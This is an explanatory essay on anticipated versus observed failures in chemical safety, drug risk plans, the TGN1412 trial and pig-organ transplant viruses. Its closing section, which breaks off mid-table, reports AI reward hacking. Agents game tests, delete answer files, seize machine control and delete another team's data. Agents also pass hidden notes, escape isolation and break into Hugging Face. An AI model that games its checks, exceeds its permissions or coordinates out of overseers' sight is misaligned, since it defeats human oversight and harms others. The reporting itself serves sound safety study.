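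The Chemical Safety Board's future is also in doubt. Congress created it in 1990 on the model of the NTSB, and it has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees. It can't issue rules or fines, but it has made more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The White House wants to close the Board because it believes the Board duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. The reactive-chemicals study is good evidence against this, because the two agencies mainly check whether companies have broken existing rules, and the Board found that more than half of the accidents involved chemicals those rules didn't cover.

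On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and 11 people died. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster* reports that members of the House of Representatives considered cutting the Board's budget to about $8.2 million as its investigators were starting work at the mill. A House committee instead approved $14 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), but the full Congress and the president still had to agree. Three seats on the Board were vacant at the end of May.

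## Medicines: drug risk plans that list identified and potential risks separately

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union must give regulators a risk management plan that lists the serious harms the drug is known to cause, those it might cause, and the areas where there is too little data to tell. The company updates the plan as evidence comes in. Because companies sort every entry and regulators keep the successive versions, researchers can count how many suspected harms were later confirmed. The counts cover entries on a list, not money or staff time, but they come closer than anything in the nuclear, aviation or chemical cases to a measured split between hypothetical and observed failures.

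The European Medicines Agency (EMA) introduced the plans in 2005. Niels Vermeer, a drug-safety researcher at Utrecht University, told the trade publication World Pharmaceuticals that until then regulators had mostly waited for reports of side effects and for whatever studies companies ran. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab was a recent example of the problems this could cause. By 2005 three patients had developed a rare and usually fatal brain infection, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Doctors then studied about 3,000 people who had taken it and estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, but with only three cases the true risk could have been between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 340. The drug returned in 2006 under strict controls.

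### The three classes

The definitions below follow the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017). Pharmacovigilance means monitoring a drug's safety while people are using it. The examples come from the first European risk plan for the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, from December 2020.

| Class | Definition | Entries for the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
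| Important identified risk | A harmful outcome, with enough scientific evidence that the medicine causes it | Severe allergic reaction |
| Important potential risk | A harmful outcome that scientists have reason to suspect the medicine of causing, without enough evidence to conclude that it does | Worse illness in vaccinated people who catch Covid |
| Missing information | A gap in knowledge about safety in some group of patients or pattern of use | Pregnancy, weakened immunity, frailty, autoimmune disease, use with other vaccines, long-term safety |

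The allergic reaction was an observed failure, which doctors had seen in the first days of vaccination in Britain. Worse illness had never been seen with this vaccine, but it was suspected because it had happened with others. In the 1960s, an experimental vaccine against a different respiratory virus had made infected infants sicker, and two of them died. Some animals that received experimental vaccines against SARS, a close relative of Covid, had also developed lung damage.

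Missing information is a separate category from hypothetical and observed failures. A company can list pregnancy because too few pregnant women have taken the product, even if it doesn't suspect any particular harm. The hazard analyses described in earlier sections have no separate list of missing information, though one might have prompted Boeing to record that it had never tested pilots with a failed vane.

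A potential risk becomes an identified one when there is strong enough evidence that the drug causes the harm, for example because patients on the drug suffer it more often than a comparison group. The company may drop a potential risk if good studies find no link. A gap in knowledge about an understudied group closes when enough people in that group have taken the drug, and if they suffer some harm, the company lists it as a risk.

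Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, later became the vaccine's most prominent risk, but it was on none of the three lists. By the end of May 2021, after about 177 million doses in Europe, the EMA had reviewed 145 reports of myocarditis, and in July it concluded that the vaccine could cause it. Myocarditis went directly onto the list of identified risks. By then, no study had confirmed that the vaccine made Covid worse.

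### Why a trial of thousands misses rare harms

About 22,000 people received the vaccine in its main trial, and only a small share of them were young men. Later European studies found roughly one extra case of myocarditis for every 18,000 to 38,000 young men after the second dose, so the trial was very unlikely to detect the problem.

Most medicines reach the market after much smaller trials. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new*, medicines, counted how many people had taken each of 498 drugs that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Vaccines had a median of 9,772. If a drug harms a fraction $p$ of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with $n$ people on the drug includes at least one case is

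$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| True frequency of the harm | 333 people | 1,787 people | 9,772 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | 83% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 16% | 62% |

If a harm occurs in none of 1,787 people who take a drug, the same bound used for aircraft failures rules out only rates above about 1 in 600. A harm at half that rate would affect more than 800 of every million people who take the drug.

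Seeing cases in a trial may not be enough to show that the drug caused them, either. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year anyway, and a drug raises this to 1.2%, which would mean 2,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million patients taking it. In a one-year trial with 1,800 people on the drug and 1,800 on a placebo, researchers should expect about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 18 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need about 43,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test.

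An international guideline from 1994 recommends that before a drug for long-term use is approved, at least 1,000 people take it, including at least 300 for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues point out that the guideline contains no calculation or other reason for these thresholds. Only one of the 101 orphan medicines for long-term use clearly met the recommendations on total numbers and six-month use, although many records lacked the figures needed to check. Rare diseases, which these medicines treat, often have too few patients for a large trial.

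The median number of people studied before approval, across all new medicines, fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 on. A growing share of drugs for rare diseases and cancers could explain much of the fall, without companies necessarily testing the same kind of drug less thoroughly. For ordinary medicines approved between 2000 and 2010, the earlier count in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* gave a median of 1,708, slightly below the figure for 2011–2023. Whatever the cause, regulators now approve many drugs with less evidence about rare harms and rely more on what they learn afterwards.

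Regulators often learn of serious risks after they approve a drug. In a 2017 paper in JAMA, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency or the manufacturer later took major safety action. There were 123 such actions in all: 3 withdrawals, 61 prominent new or strengthened warnings on the label and 59 safety announcements. For half of the affected drugs, the first action came more than four years after approval. The 32% includes warnings about harms that someone had suspected at approval, so it isn't the share of drugs with completely unexpected harms. The European and Japanese plans give a better idea of how often regulators had anticipated a problem.

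### How many suspicions turned out to be right

*Development of safety concerns within RMPs after approval* (Vermeer, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2013) tracked the plans for 17 biologicals, which are drugs made from living sources. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns in Japanese Risk Management Plans* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) tracked those for 38 drugs of all types in Japan, which has used the same three classes since 2013.

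| | Europe, 17 biologicals | Japan, 38 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | November 2005 to December 2009 | April 2014 to March 2015 |
| Follow-up | About 5 years (median) | 8 years |
| Identified risks at approval | 49 (20%) | 155 (47%) |
| Potential risks at approval | 99 (39%) | 119 (36%) |
| Missing information at approval | 103 (41%) | 59 (18%) |
| Potential risks later moved to another class | 20 | 14 |
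| Potential risks later dropped | 9 | 0 |
| Identified risks added from outside the lists | 21 | 29 |

Potential risks made up between a third and two fifths of the entries in each set of plans. The main difference was in missing information, which companies listed about four times as often per drug in Europe. In a larger European study by Vermeer's group, *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014), potential risks and missing information together made up 74% of the more than 600 concerns listed for 48 drugs. On paper at least, drug companies and regulators therefore paid more attention at approval to uncertain harms than to confirmed ones.

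After five years, companies had resolved only 20.7% of the original uncertainties in the plans for the 48 drugs, and had added new ones at a similar rate. In the 2013 study, potential risks changed status at a rate of 8.4% a year. If that continued, half of them would still be listed as potential after about eight years. Ishiguro and colleagues found that changes were even rarer in Japan, where 105 of the 119 potential risks were still listed as potential after eight years.

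A risk that remains unconfirmed may still be real. Vermeer suggested that five years may be too short to study cancer, and that companies sometimes add new knowledge to a drug's product information without updating the plan. Japan's guideline has no criteria for removing a risk, and about 80% of the extra studies after approval have no control group, so they are poorly suited to showing whether a drug causes a harm. We therefore can't tell from the Japanese plans whether the 105 remaining suspicions were right, wrong, or never properly tested. In Europe, companies removed 4 of 20 concerns without new data, so those removals are little evidence of whether the risks were real.

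The counts also show how many of the harms confirmed after approval had already been listed as potential risks. In Japan, 43 new identified risks appeared over eight years, and companies had already listed 14 of them (33%) as potential. In the European study, the share was about half, assuming nearly all the potential risks that changed class became identified risks. That is somewhat below the 59% of antibiotic incidents that hospital teams had predicted in the study described earlier, though the definitions differ too much for a close comparison. Hypothetical analysis gave regulators early notice of a substantial share of the confirmed harms, but they would have missed at least as many if they had monitored only the suspected ones.

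Ishiguro and colleagues attribute 13 of the 14 upgrades and 22 of the 29 newly identified risks to monitoring in ordinary use. This probably overstates monitoring's role a little, because they attributed a change to it whenever the regulator's published reviews didn't mention a trial or laboratory study as the reason.

### Why the 2017 guidance shortened the lists

Under the older European guidance, a risk was important if it could affect the balance between a drug's benefits and harms, so companies could list many risks, including well-known side effects that doctors already managed routinely. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency told them to concentrate on risks that called for action. An identified risk now belongs in the plan if it needs further study or specific steps to protect patients. A potential risk belongs there if confirming it would change the balance of benefit and harm, and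 it would usually need further study too. Missing information belongs there only if there is a scientific reason to expect that the drug's safety might differ in the understudied group.

The agency wanted plans in proportion to the risk. Companies removed entries such as "use in children" for drugs that regulators had not authorised for children, or "severe kidney disease" for drugs that the kidneys barely process. *Impact of Changing Regulations and the Dynamic Nature of European Risk Management Plans* (Holm, Ruppert and Ramsden, 2022) traced 197 concerns through 64 versions of the plans for seven products from Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug company. The company removed 129 concerns and reclassified 19. The drug maker Janssen also reported, in *Risk Management Plans*, that its number of concerns fell substantially after it reassessed its lists.

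The change seems sensible, because hundreds of entries that nobody acts on can hide the few that matter. But it makes later counts harder to interpret. A potential risk may have disappeared from a European plan after 2017 because a study cleared the drug or because the definition changed. A researcher who counted both kinds of removal as false alarms would overstate how often the original analysts were wrong.

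Japan has the opposite problem, because companies there end whole plans while doubts remain. According to *Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan*, companies had ended the plans for 69 of 72 drugs that had completed a mandatory review, usually held eight or ten years after approval. For 16 of those 69, the leaflet that doctors rely on left out at least one important potential risk. Kameyama, Ide and Maeda (2026), in *Important potential risks not reflected in Japanese drug labeling*, warn that doctors may have no easy way to learn about it. Kletz worried about chemical companies forgetting accidents, but a suspected risk is even easier to forget because there is no accident to remember.

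### TGN1412: a dose 500 times below the safe one for monkeys

Risk plans come at the end of a drug's development. At the beginning, researchers have to choose the first human dose without any record of how the drug affects people. On 13 March 2006, a dose chosen this way nearly killed six healthy men at a private trial unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London.

The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that a small German company, TeGenero, developed to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It acted on T cells, white blood cells that direct the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to become active, one of them through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 attached to CD28 and activated the cell without the other signal. In animals this mainly multiplied a type of T cell that calms the immune system, and TeGenero hoped for the same effect in people.

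Monkeys had received 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. Some had a moderate rise in cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, but none fell ill. TeGenero converted this dose to a human equivalent using the standard adjustment for body size, then divided by the usual safety factor of 10:

$$50 \times 0.32 = 16\ \text{mg/kg}, \qquad \frac{16}{10} = 1.6\ \text{mg/kg}$$

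The company went further and chose 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. This was very cautious by the rules of the time.

Staff dosed eight volunteers about ten minutes apart, giving six the drug and two a placebo. Within an hour or two, the six who received the drug had headaches, pain, fever and falling blood pressure, and within 16 hours all six were in intensive care. Their T cells had released a flood of cytokines, and several organs failed. All six survived, but the damage led to amputations of fingers and toes, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006). The two men on placebo had no such reaction, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*.

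The British regulator found that staff had followed the agreed protocol and given the correct dose, and it found no contamination (BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*). An expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, concluded that the company had met the rules on animal and laboratory studies but that those studies had not predicted a safe dose. Later research suggested why the monkeys had stayed healthy. Human memory T cells, which form after an infection, carry the receptor CD28 and can release large amounts of cytokines when it is activated. The corresponding cells in these monkeys lack CD28, so the species was a poor model for this reaction.

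### What the drug's mechanism could have revealed

An analyst could have asked how much of the target the first dose would occupy, instead of how much drug a monkey could tolerate. For a man of 70 kilograms, 0.1 mg/kg comes to 7 milligrams. Spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half the available CD28 receptors at about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, so the occupied share would have been roughly

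$$\frac{18.7}{18.7 + 1.9} \approx 91\%$$

A dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, some 90 times lower than the one given, would have occupied only 10% of the receptors. The company's large safety margin applied to monkeys' general health, but almost no margin remained for the drug's intended effect on human T cells. Tests on human cells after the trial also indicated that the volunteers had received close to the maximum stimulating dose.

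Researchers could do this calculation before any accident, using the drug's measured binding strength, if they were willing to treat its intended effect as a possible hazard. Doctors had also observed a relevant failure. They had known since the 1980s that OKT3, an antibody that activates T cells through another receptor, could cause a dangerous release of cytokines after the first dose. There may have been a closer precedent, but TeGenero could not have learned from it because it was unpublished. In *Bad Pharma* (2012), the physician Ben Goldacre recounts that Duff's group learned of a study from about ten years earlier in which one person had fallen ill after receiving antibodies to three T-cell receptors, including CD28.

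It is less clear that anyone could have predicted the full reaction. TGN1412 provoked little response when researchers just mixed it with human blood cells, and a team of 20 at a British government laboratory needed six months to reproduce the reaction, according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*. One method that worked was to fix the antibody to a plastic surface first. A conscientious company could have done the obvious test on human cells and been reassured. But knowing that the drug was a powerful activator and had never been tested in a person was reason enough to choose a much lower dose, even without foreseeing organ failure.

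### New rules for the first dose

Duff's group made 22 recommendations. One was to give the first dose of a drug of this type to a single person and wait before treating anyone else, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. Everyone who received TGN1412 became severely ill, so waiting would have spared five of the six men. It would work less well for a reaction that affects one person in ten, because the first volunteer would have a 90% chance of not having it. The group also wanted regulators to consult independent experts and companies to share unpublished results from early trials.

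In 2007 the EMA issued guidance for risky first trials in people that introduced the minimum anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Researchers estimate it from how strongly the drug binds to its target, tests on human cells and animal data. If it gives a lower starting dose than the traditional calculation from animal toxicity, they should normally use the lower dose. The accident led regulators to require a hypothetical analysis that the company could already have done.

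A Russian company later tried the new approach on TGN1412 itself. It restarted human trials of the drug under another name at 0.0001 mg/kg, a thousandth of the London dose, and increased the dose in small steps. The volunteers did not have the dangerous cytokine release, and the drug had some of the calming effect that TeGenero had hoped for.

The new rules concentrated on the first dose, but the next disaster happened during repeated dosing. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking daily doses of an experimental drug that acted on the nervous system. One of them went to hospital on a Sunday evening, and the next morning staff gave the other five in his group another dose before anyone had established what was wrong with him. The man in hospital died a week later, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. In 2017 the EMA extended its guidance to cover dose increases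 and repeated dosing, and told researchers to set out in advance when they would stop.

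## Pig-organ transplants: a feared infection with no recorded human case

Unlike a dangerous drug, which harms the people who take it, a transplanted pig organ might also endanger the patient's family, doctors and strangers if it passed on a virus that then spread. Surgeons are interested in pig organs because there are too few human ones. Nearly 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and about 11 of them die each day, according to HealthDay's *Pig Kidney Kept Man Alive For A Year* (2026).

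Among pig viruses, regulators worried most about the porcine endogenous retrovirus, or PERV. Retroviruses copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Long ago some of them did this in the egg or sperm cells of pigs' ancestors, so every pig now inherits the viral genes. *Virus Safety of Xenotransplantation* (Denner, 2022) reports that there are usually around 60 copies per cell. (Xenotransplantation is transplantation between species.) Breeders can free a herd of most other viruses by choosing uninfected animals or delivering piglets by caesarean section, but neither method works against a virus in the pig's own genome.

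PERV does not seem to make pigs ill, but its close relatives are associated with leukaemia and immune deficiency in mice, cats and koalas, according to a briefing document from the FDA (2022), the US drug regulator. HIV, also a retrovirus, came from animals. *The potential advantages of transplanting organs from pig to man* describes a worst case in which a reactivated pig virus would cause an epidemic.

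### From a laboratory dish to a halt in trials

In March 1997 the virologist Robin Weiss and his colleagues in London reported that PERV from pig cells could infect human cells in the laboratory. To start an epidemic, the virus would also have to infect a living patient, cause disease and spread to other people. The only evidence for these further steps was the behaviour of related viruses.

The CDC's 2001 *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* reports that human blood serum destroys PERV in the laboratory, but that the virus becomes resistant after growing once in human cells. This made it harder to rely on the body's defences. Researchers planned to prevent rejection by removing patients' antibodies against pig tissue or by altering pigs so that antibodies would not attack their organs, but these measures might also protect the virus.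 A good safety record with ordinary pig tissue would therefore be only partly reassuring about modified pigs.

US health agencies had already published draft rules on animal infections in September 1996, before Weiss's result. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons called the draft an unnecessary intrusion into surgery, while a group of 44 virologists wanted strict regulation. On 16 October 1997 the FDA put all trials of pig tissue on hold until their sponsors had:

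- a sensitive test for infectious PERV in the pig tissue
- a way to test patients for PERV afterwards and follow their health
- consent forms explaining that PERV could infect human cells in the laboratory

An FDA advisory panel discussed the hold that December. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that doctors had by then treated about 100 patients with fetal pig brain tissue or with devices that passed their plasma over pig liver cells. Genetic tests of the patients' blood cells had found no PERV, but nobody had an antibody test, which can reveal infections that genetic tests miss. Ronald Desrosiers, a Harvard microbiologist, thought all the patients might be infected and said he would not transplant tissue known to carry an infectious agent. The panel's chairman, the surgeon Hugh Auchincloss, did not want to deny patients a useful treatment over an uncertain danger. "There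 isn't any data so we've moved into the realm of opinion," he said. Most of the panel favoured letting some trials continue while researchers studied animals and the patients already treated.

The 2001 guideline called for lifelong monitoring of recipients. Doctors should test their blood often at first, for instance two, four and six weeks after the operation. They should also store samples taken before surgery, at about one month and six months after it, yearly for two years, and then every five years for life. Sponsors should keep the samples for 50 years, partly because some viruses lie dormant for a long time. If a strange disease appeared decades later, investigators could look for its cause in the stored blood. The guideline also told sponsors to offer counselling to patients' close contacts.

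### No infections in 160 patients

*Search for cross-species transmission of porcine endogenous retrovirus* (Paradis et al., 1999) was the largest early check for infection in people exposed to living pig tissue. It covered 160 patients treated up to 12 years earlier. Some had received pig skin for burns or pig pancreatic cells for diabetes, and others had had their blood passed through a pig organ outside the body. The researchers tested for both viral genes and antibodies, which filled the gap that had troubled the FDA's panel. They found no PERV infection, even though 23 patients still had pig cells in their blood.

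The study came from Imutran, a company developing pig organs for transplant, and the CDC, the US public-health agency. Imutran had an interest in finding no infections, but the CDC's involvement makes the finding more credible. A bigger weakness is that few of the patients resembled someone with a transplanted pig kidney, who needs immune-suppressing drugs and may keep the organ for months or years. Only 36 of the 160 had suppressed immune systems, according to the Indian Transplant Newsletter's *Xenotransplantation* (2000). The table applies the bound used earlier for aircraft failures to the study's subgroups.

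| Patients | Number | Highest infection rate still reasonably compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 160 | About 1 in 53 |
| People with suppressed immune systems | 36 | About 1 in 12 |
| People with pig cells still in their blood | 23 | About 1 in 8 |

The study therefore makes it unlikely that PERV infects most recipients, or even one in ten if the whole group is representative. It can't rule out rare infections. If PERV infected 1 patient in 1,000, a study of 160 patients would still have an 85% chance of finding no cases.

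Rare infections could matter if pig organs became common. Surgeons in the United States transplant about 25,000 kidneys a year. If they transplanted as many pig kidneys, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 25 infected patients a year. Suppose each infected person passed the virus to $R$ others on average. As long as $R$ is below 1, each year's transplants would eventually lead to

$$\frac{25}{1-R}$$

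infections in all, which is 50 if $R$ is 0.5 and 250 if it is 0.9. If $R$ is 1 or more, the outbreak need not die out, and the formula no longer applies. The 160 patients provide no information about $R$ because none of them had the virus to pass on. Both sides could therefore accept the result and still disagree about the danger to the public.

Later animal studies and trials have not produced a confirmed human case either. The closest result came from an experiment in which researchers put pig and human cells into the same mice and often found PERV sequences in the human cells. They traced this to a mouse virus, which had supplied the outer coat that let PERV enter the cells. PERV could not infect a patient this way without the mouse virus.

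A positive test for PERV genes in a patient could also be misleading, because stray pig cells spread through the recipient's body and carry the genes with them, as Denner (2024) explains in *Monitoring for PERV Following Xenotransplantation*. Laboratories can recognise these cells by another stretch of pig DNA, which occurs more than 100,000 times in each cell. To prove infection, they have to show that the virus is in human cells. Denner prefers to test for antibodies and expects transplant patients to make them, since patients with human transplants respond to vaccines. The 2001 guideline expresses less confidence in antibody tests for people with suppressed immune systems.

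### Disabling about 60 viruses

Geneticists later found a way to remove most of the hazard from the pig itself. In 2015 a team led by George Church at Harvard used CRISPR gene editing to disable all 62 copies of PERV in a line of pig kidney cells, which reduced infection of human cells in the laboratory at least a thousandfold. Two years later, Church's collaborators at the company eGenesis reported live pigs with all 25 of their copies disabled. The pigs the company uses as kidney donors have 59 disabled copies.

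The edits damage the gene for reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that a retrovirus uses to turn its genes into DNA. Denner explains that edited pig cells can still release virus particles, which can probably enter human cells but can't insert their genes there. Human cells contain some reverse transcriptase of their own, which could conceivably make up for the damaged enzyme, though Denner thinks it is unlikely to do so fully. CRISPR may also cut DNA in unintended places, and breeding large herds of edited pigs will be difficult.

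A cheaper precaution is to choose pigs that lack one type of the virus, PERV-C. PERV-C does not infect human cells, but it can combine with PERV-A to form a hybrid about 500 times as infective as PERV-A alone, according to the FDA. United Therapeutics, the other leading American supplier, makes ten genetic changes to its pigs but leaves the PERV copies intact. The two companies have thus made different decisions about how much to do to prevent the same hypothetical infection.

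### The virus in the 2022 heart

On 7 January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart disease, a heart from a United Therapeutics pig. The heart worked well for almost seven weeks, then stiffened and failed. Bennett died two months after the operation. Tests had found rising amounts of DNA in his blood from porcine cytomegalovirus, a different pig virus from PERV.

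Researchers already knew that this virus was dangerous to transplants in animals. Baboons given infected pig hearts had died sooner than those given clean ones, and infected pig kidneys had also failed earlier. In one of the baboon studies the FDA describes, two recipients tested positive even though blood tests of the donor pigs had missed the virus, which was present in the pigs' organs. Missing the virus in Bennett's donor was therefore a known kind of testing error, and breeders could have excluded the virus with established methods.

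How much the virus contributed to Bennett's death is disputed. Denner says that unsuitable tests missed the virus and that it contributed to the chain of events that killed him. A 2026 expert consensus by Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, in *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, says slightly more cautiously that the virus "likely contributed" to the shorter survival of the heart. The surgeons' 2023 report in *The Lancet* listed the virus as one of three possible causes of the damage to the heart. The others were rejection by antibodies and a treatment made from donated human antibodies, which had bound to the pig heart. Because Bennett had all three problems, researchers can't tell from his case alone which mattered most.

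*Microchimerism, PERV and Xenotransplantation* points out that there is no evidence that the virus infected Bennett's own cells. It multiplied in the pig heart, where no pig immune system could restrain it. His case is therefore a serious observed failure, but not the infection that regulators had feared in 1997. The surgeons reported no transmission of PERV, though they did not say how sensitive their test was. Hawthorne and colleagues now want breeders to exclude porcine cytomegalovirus from all donor herds. Their review found no documented human infection with PERV as of August 2026.

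### The kidney patients

The first living person to receive a modified pig kidney, in March 2024, died 52 days later of heart problems that his doctors considered unrelated to the transplant. Tim Andrews received one at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2025, and it kept him off dialysis for 271 days. His doctors monitored him for pig infections and detected no transmission, according to the Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026), but they had to reduce his immune-suppressing drugs after about six months because of an infection. Its small blood vessels later became damaged, and the kidney failed. Andrews received a human kidney in January 2026.

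IBTimes Australia's *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant Trials* reports that by September 2026, five people had received eGenesis kidneys at the hospital, and three of the organs had worked for more than eight months. That November, Molly Falco became the first person known to have lived for a year with a pig kidney. HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026) reports that eGenesis planned to start a 33-patient trial in January 2027, and that United Therapeutics had two kidney trials under way and permission for a small heart trial.

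Even if all 33 patients in the eGenesis trial stay free of PERV, we will learn little about the original risk. The company has disabled the virus in its pigs, so the absence of infection could mean that the editing worked or that it was never necessary. Patients with United Therapeutics kidneys will provide a better test, because their organs still carry intact copies of the virus.

### Was the precaution worth its cost?

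Critics of the precaution can point out that millions of people have handled pigs without apparent harm. Hawthorne and colleagues report no evidence of PERV infection among farm workers, slaughterhouse staff or butchers with long exposure. After the 1999 study, BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, said there was no evidence that pig viruses put people at risk. Denner considers it unclear whether disabling PERV is necessary. The hold also interrupted research on Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases, which had few good treatments. Fear of an epidemic may also have discouraged investment, although that loss would be hard to measure.

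The more serious charge, that the hold caused deaths among people waiting for organs, is much weaker. The FDA's 2022 document attributes the lack of whole-organ trials to rejection, which researchers could not overcome until they had efficient gene editing. Without the hold, surgeons in 1998 would still have had no pig kidney that could survive in a person for months.

Defenders can also argue that the FDA asked for things that companies could provide. The hold set conditions for running trials rather than banning them permanently, and better tests were useful whether or not the virus proved dangerous. Some of the people at risk had never agreed to take part. Antonio Benedi, a transplant recipient who spoke at the 1997 meeting, said he would have refused his own transplant if it might have given his family a virus with unknown dangers.

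The hold seems proportionate, given that about 100 patients had been treated, there was no antibody test and the retrovirus could infect human cells. Nobody could have known in 1997 that no cases would follow, so their absence doesn't show that the hold was a mistake. Storing samples for 50 years is harder to justify for every product. In 2022 the FDA asked its advisers whether to relax that expectation, and it had already relaxed some of its rules for a skin graft grown alongside well-studied mouse cells. The case for keeping samples is stronger for whole pig organs, because so few people have received them and some donor pigs still carry intact viruses.

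## AI reward hacking: from a predicted failure to the incidents of 2026

Reward hacking is an AI system's pursuit of a high score by means its designers did not intend. Researchers described it as a safety problem in 2016, and it led to a serious incident ten years later. In July 2026, AI programs that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into another company's computers while trying to improve their scores. By contrast, regulators feared a pig-virus infection in 1997, and almost thirty years later nobody has recorded one.

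A simple example is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by trying many small changes and keeping the versions that score best. Its developers gave it a broken sorting program and a test that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

### A falling tower, a cleaning robot and a boat on fire

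Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move fast and got tall ones that covered ground by falling over. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program in the run then got full marks.

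In 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed reward hacking among five problems that could cause accidents. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could therefore stop looking for it. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. Their suggested remedies included isolating a system from its own scoring and planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires, which would alert developers if the system exploited one. They focused on practical engineering and avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought encouraged imprecise speculation.

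Later that year, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

In 2016, reward hacking had been seen only in tests. Only arguments supported the prediction that it would become more common or cause harm outside a simulator.

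### How often current models cheat

Language models now learn partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore reinforces any cheat that scores well. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in. A model had to recreate a piece of software that it could test only from outside. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

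Developers can't check every task at this scale, so some tasks can't be done as intended. In one, an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a job by itself) had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page had no setting for the time. The agent took full control of its machine and used that control to change the time. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, but that all current leading models still hack rewards. It also finds it hard to draw the line between hacks and acceptable shortcuts, since users often want a clever shortcut.

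Models sometimes cheat even when they understand the task. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. METR concluded that the models recognised that users would not want the cheating and cheated anyway.

Two sets of tests from late 2026 measured how often AI models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Some of the Gray Swan figures below come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

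| Developer | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 75% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 78% (Grok) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude model cheated far less often than Google's and xAI's models in both tests, but nearly three times as often in one test as in the other. These rates depend on the test as much as on the model, so an analyst couldn't use them in a fault tree like the failure rate of a pump. CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika says that telling a model to do its own work can also sometimes limit cheating.

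### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for companies and researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other.

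Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

OpenAI's report lists several earlier signs of trouble. For example, the agents had started leaving each other messages on a shared internal service that supplied them with software.

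| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left each other notes during training and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed around 26 May |
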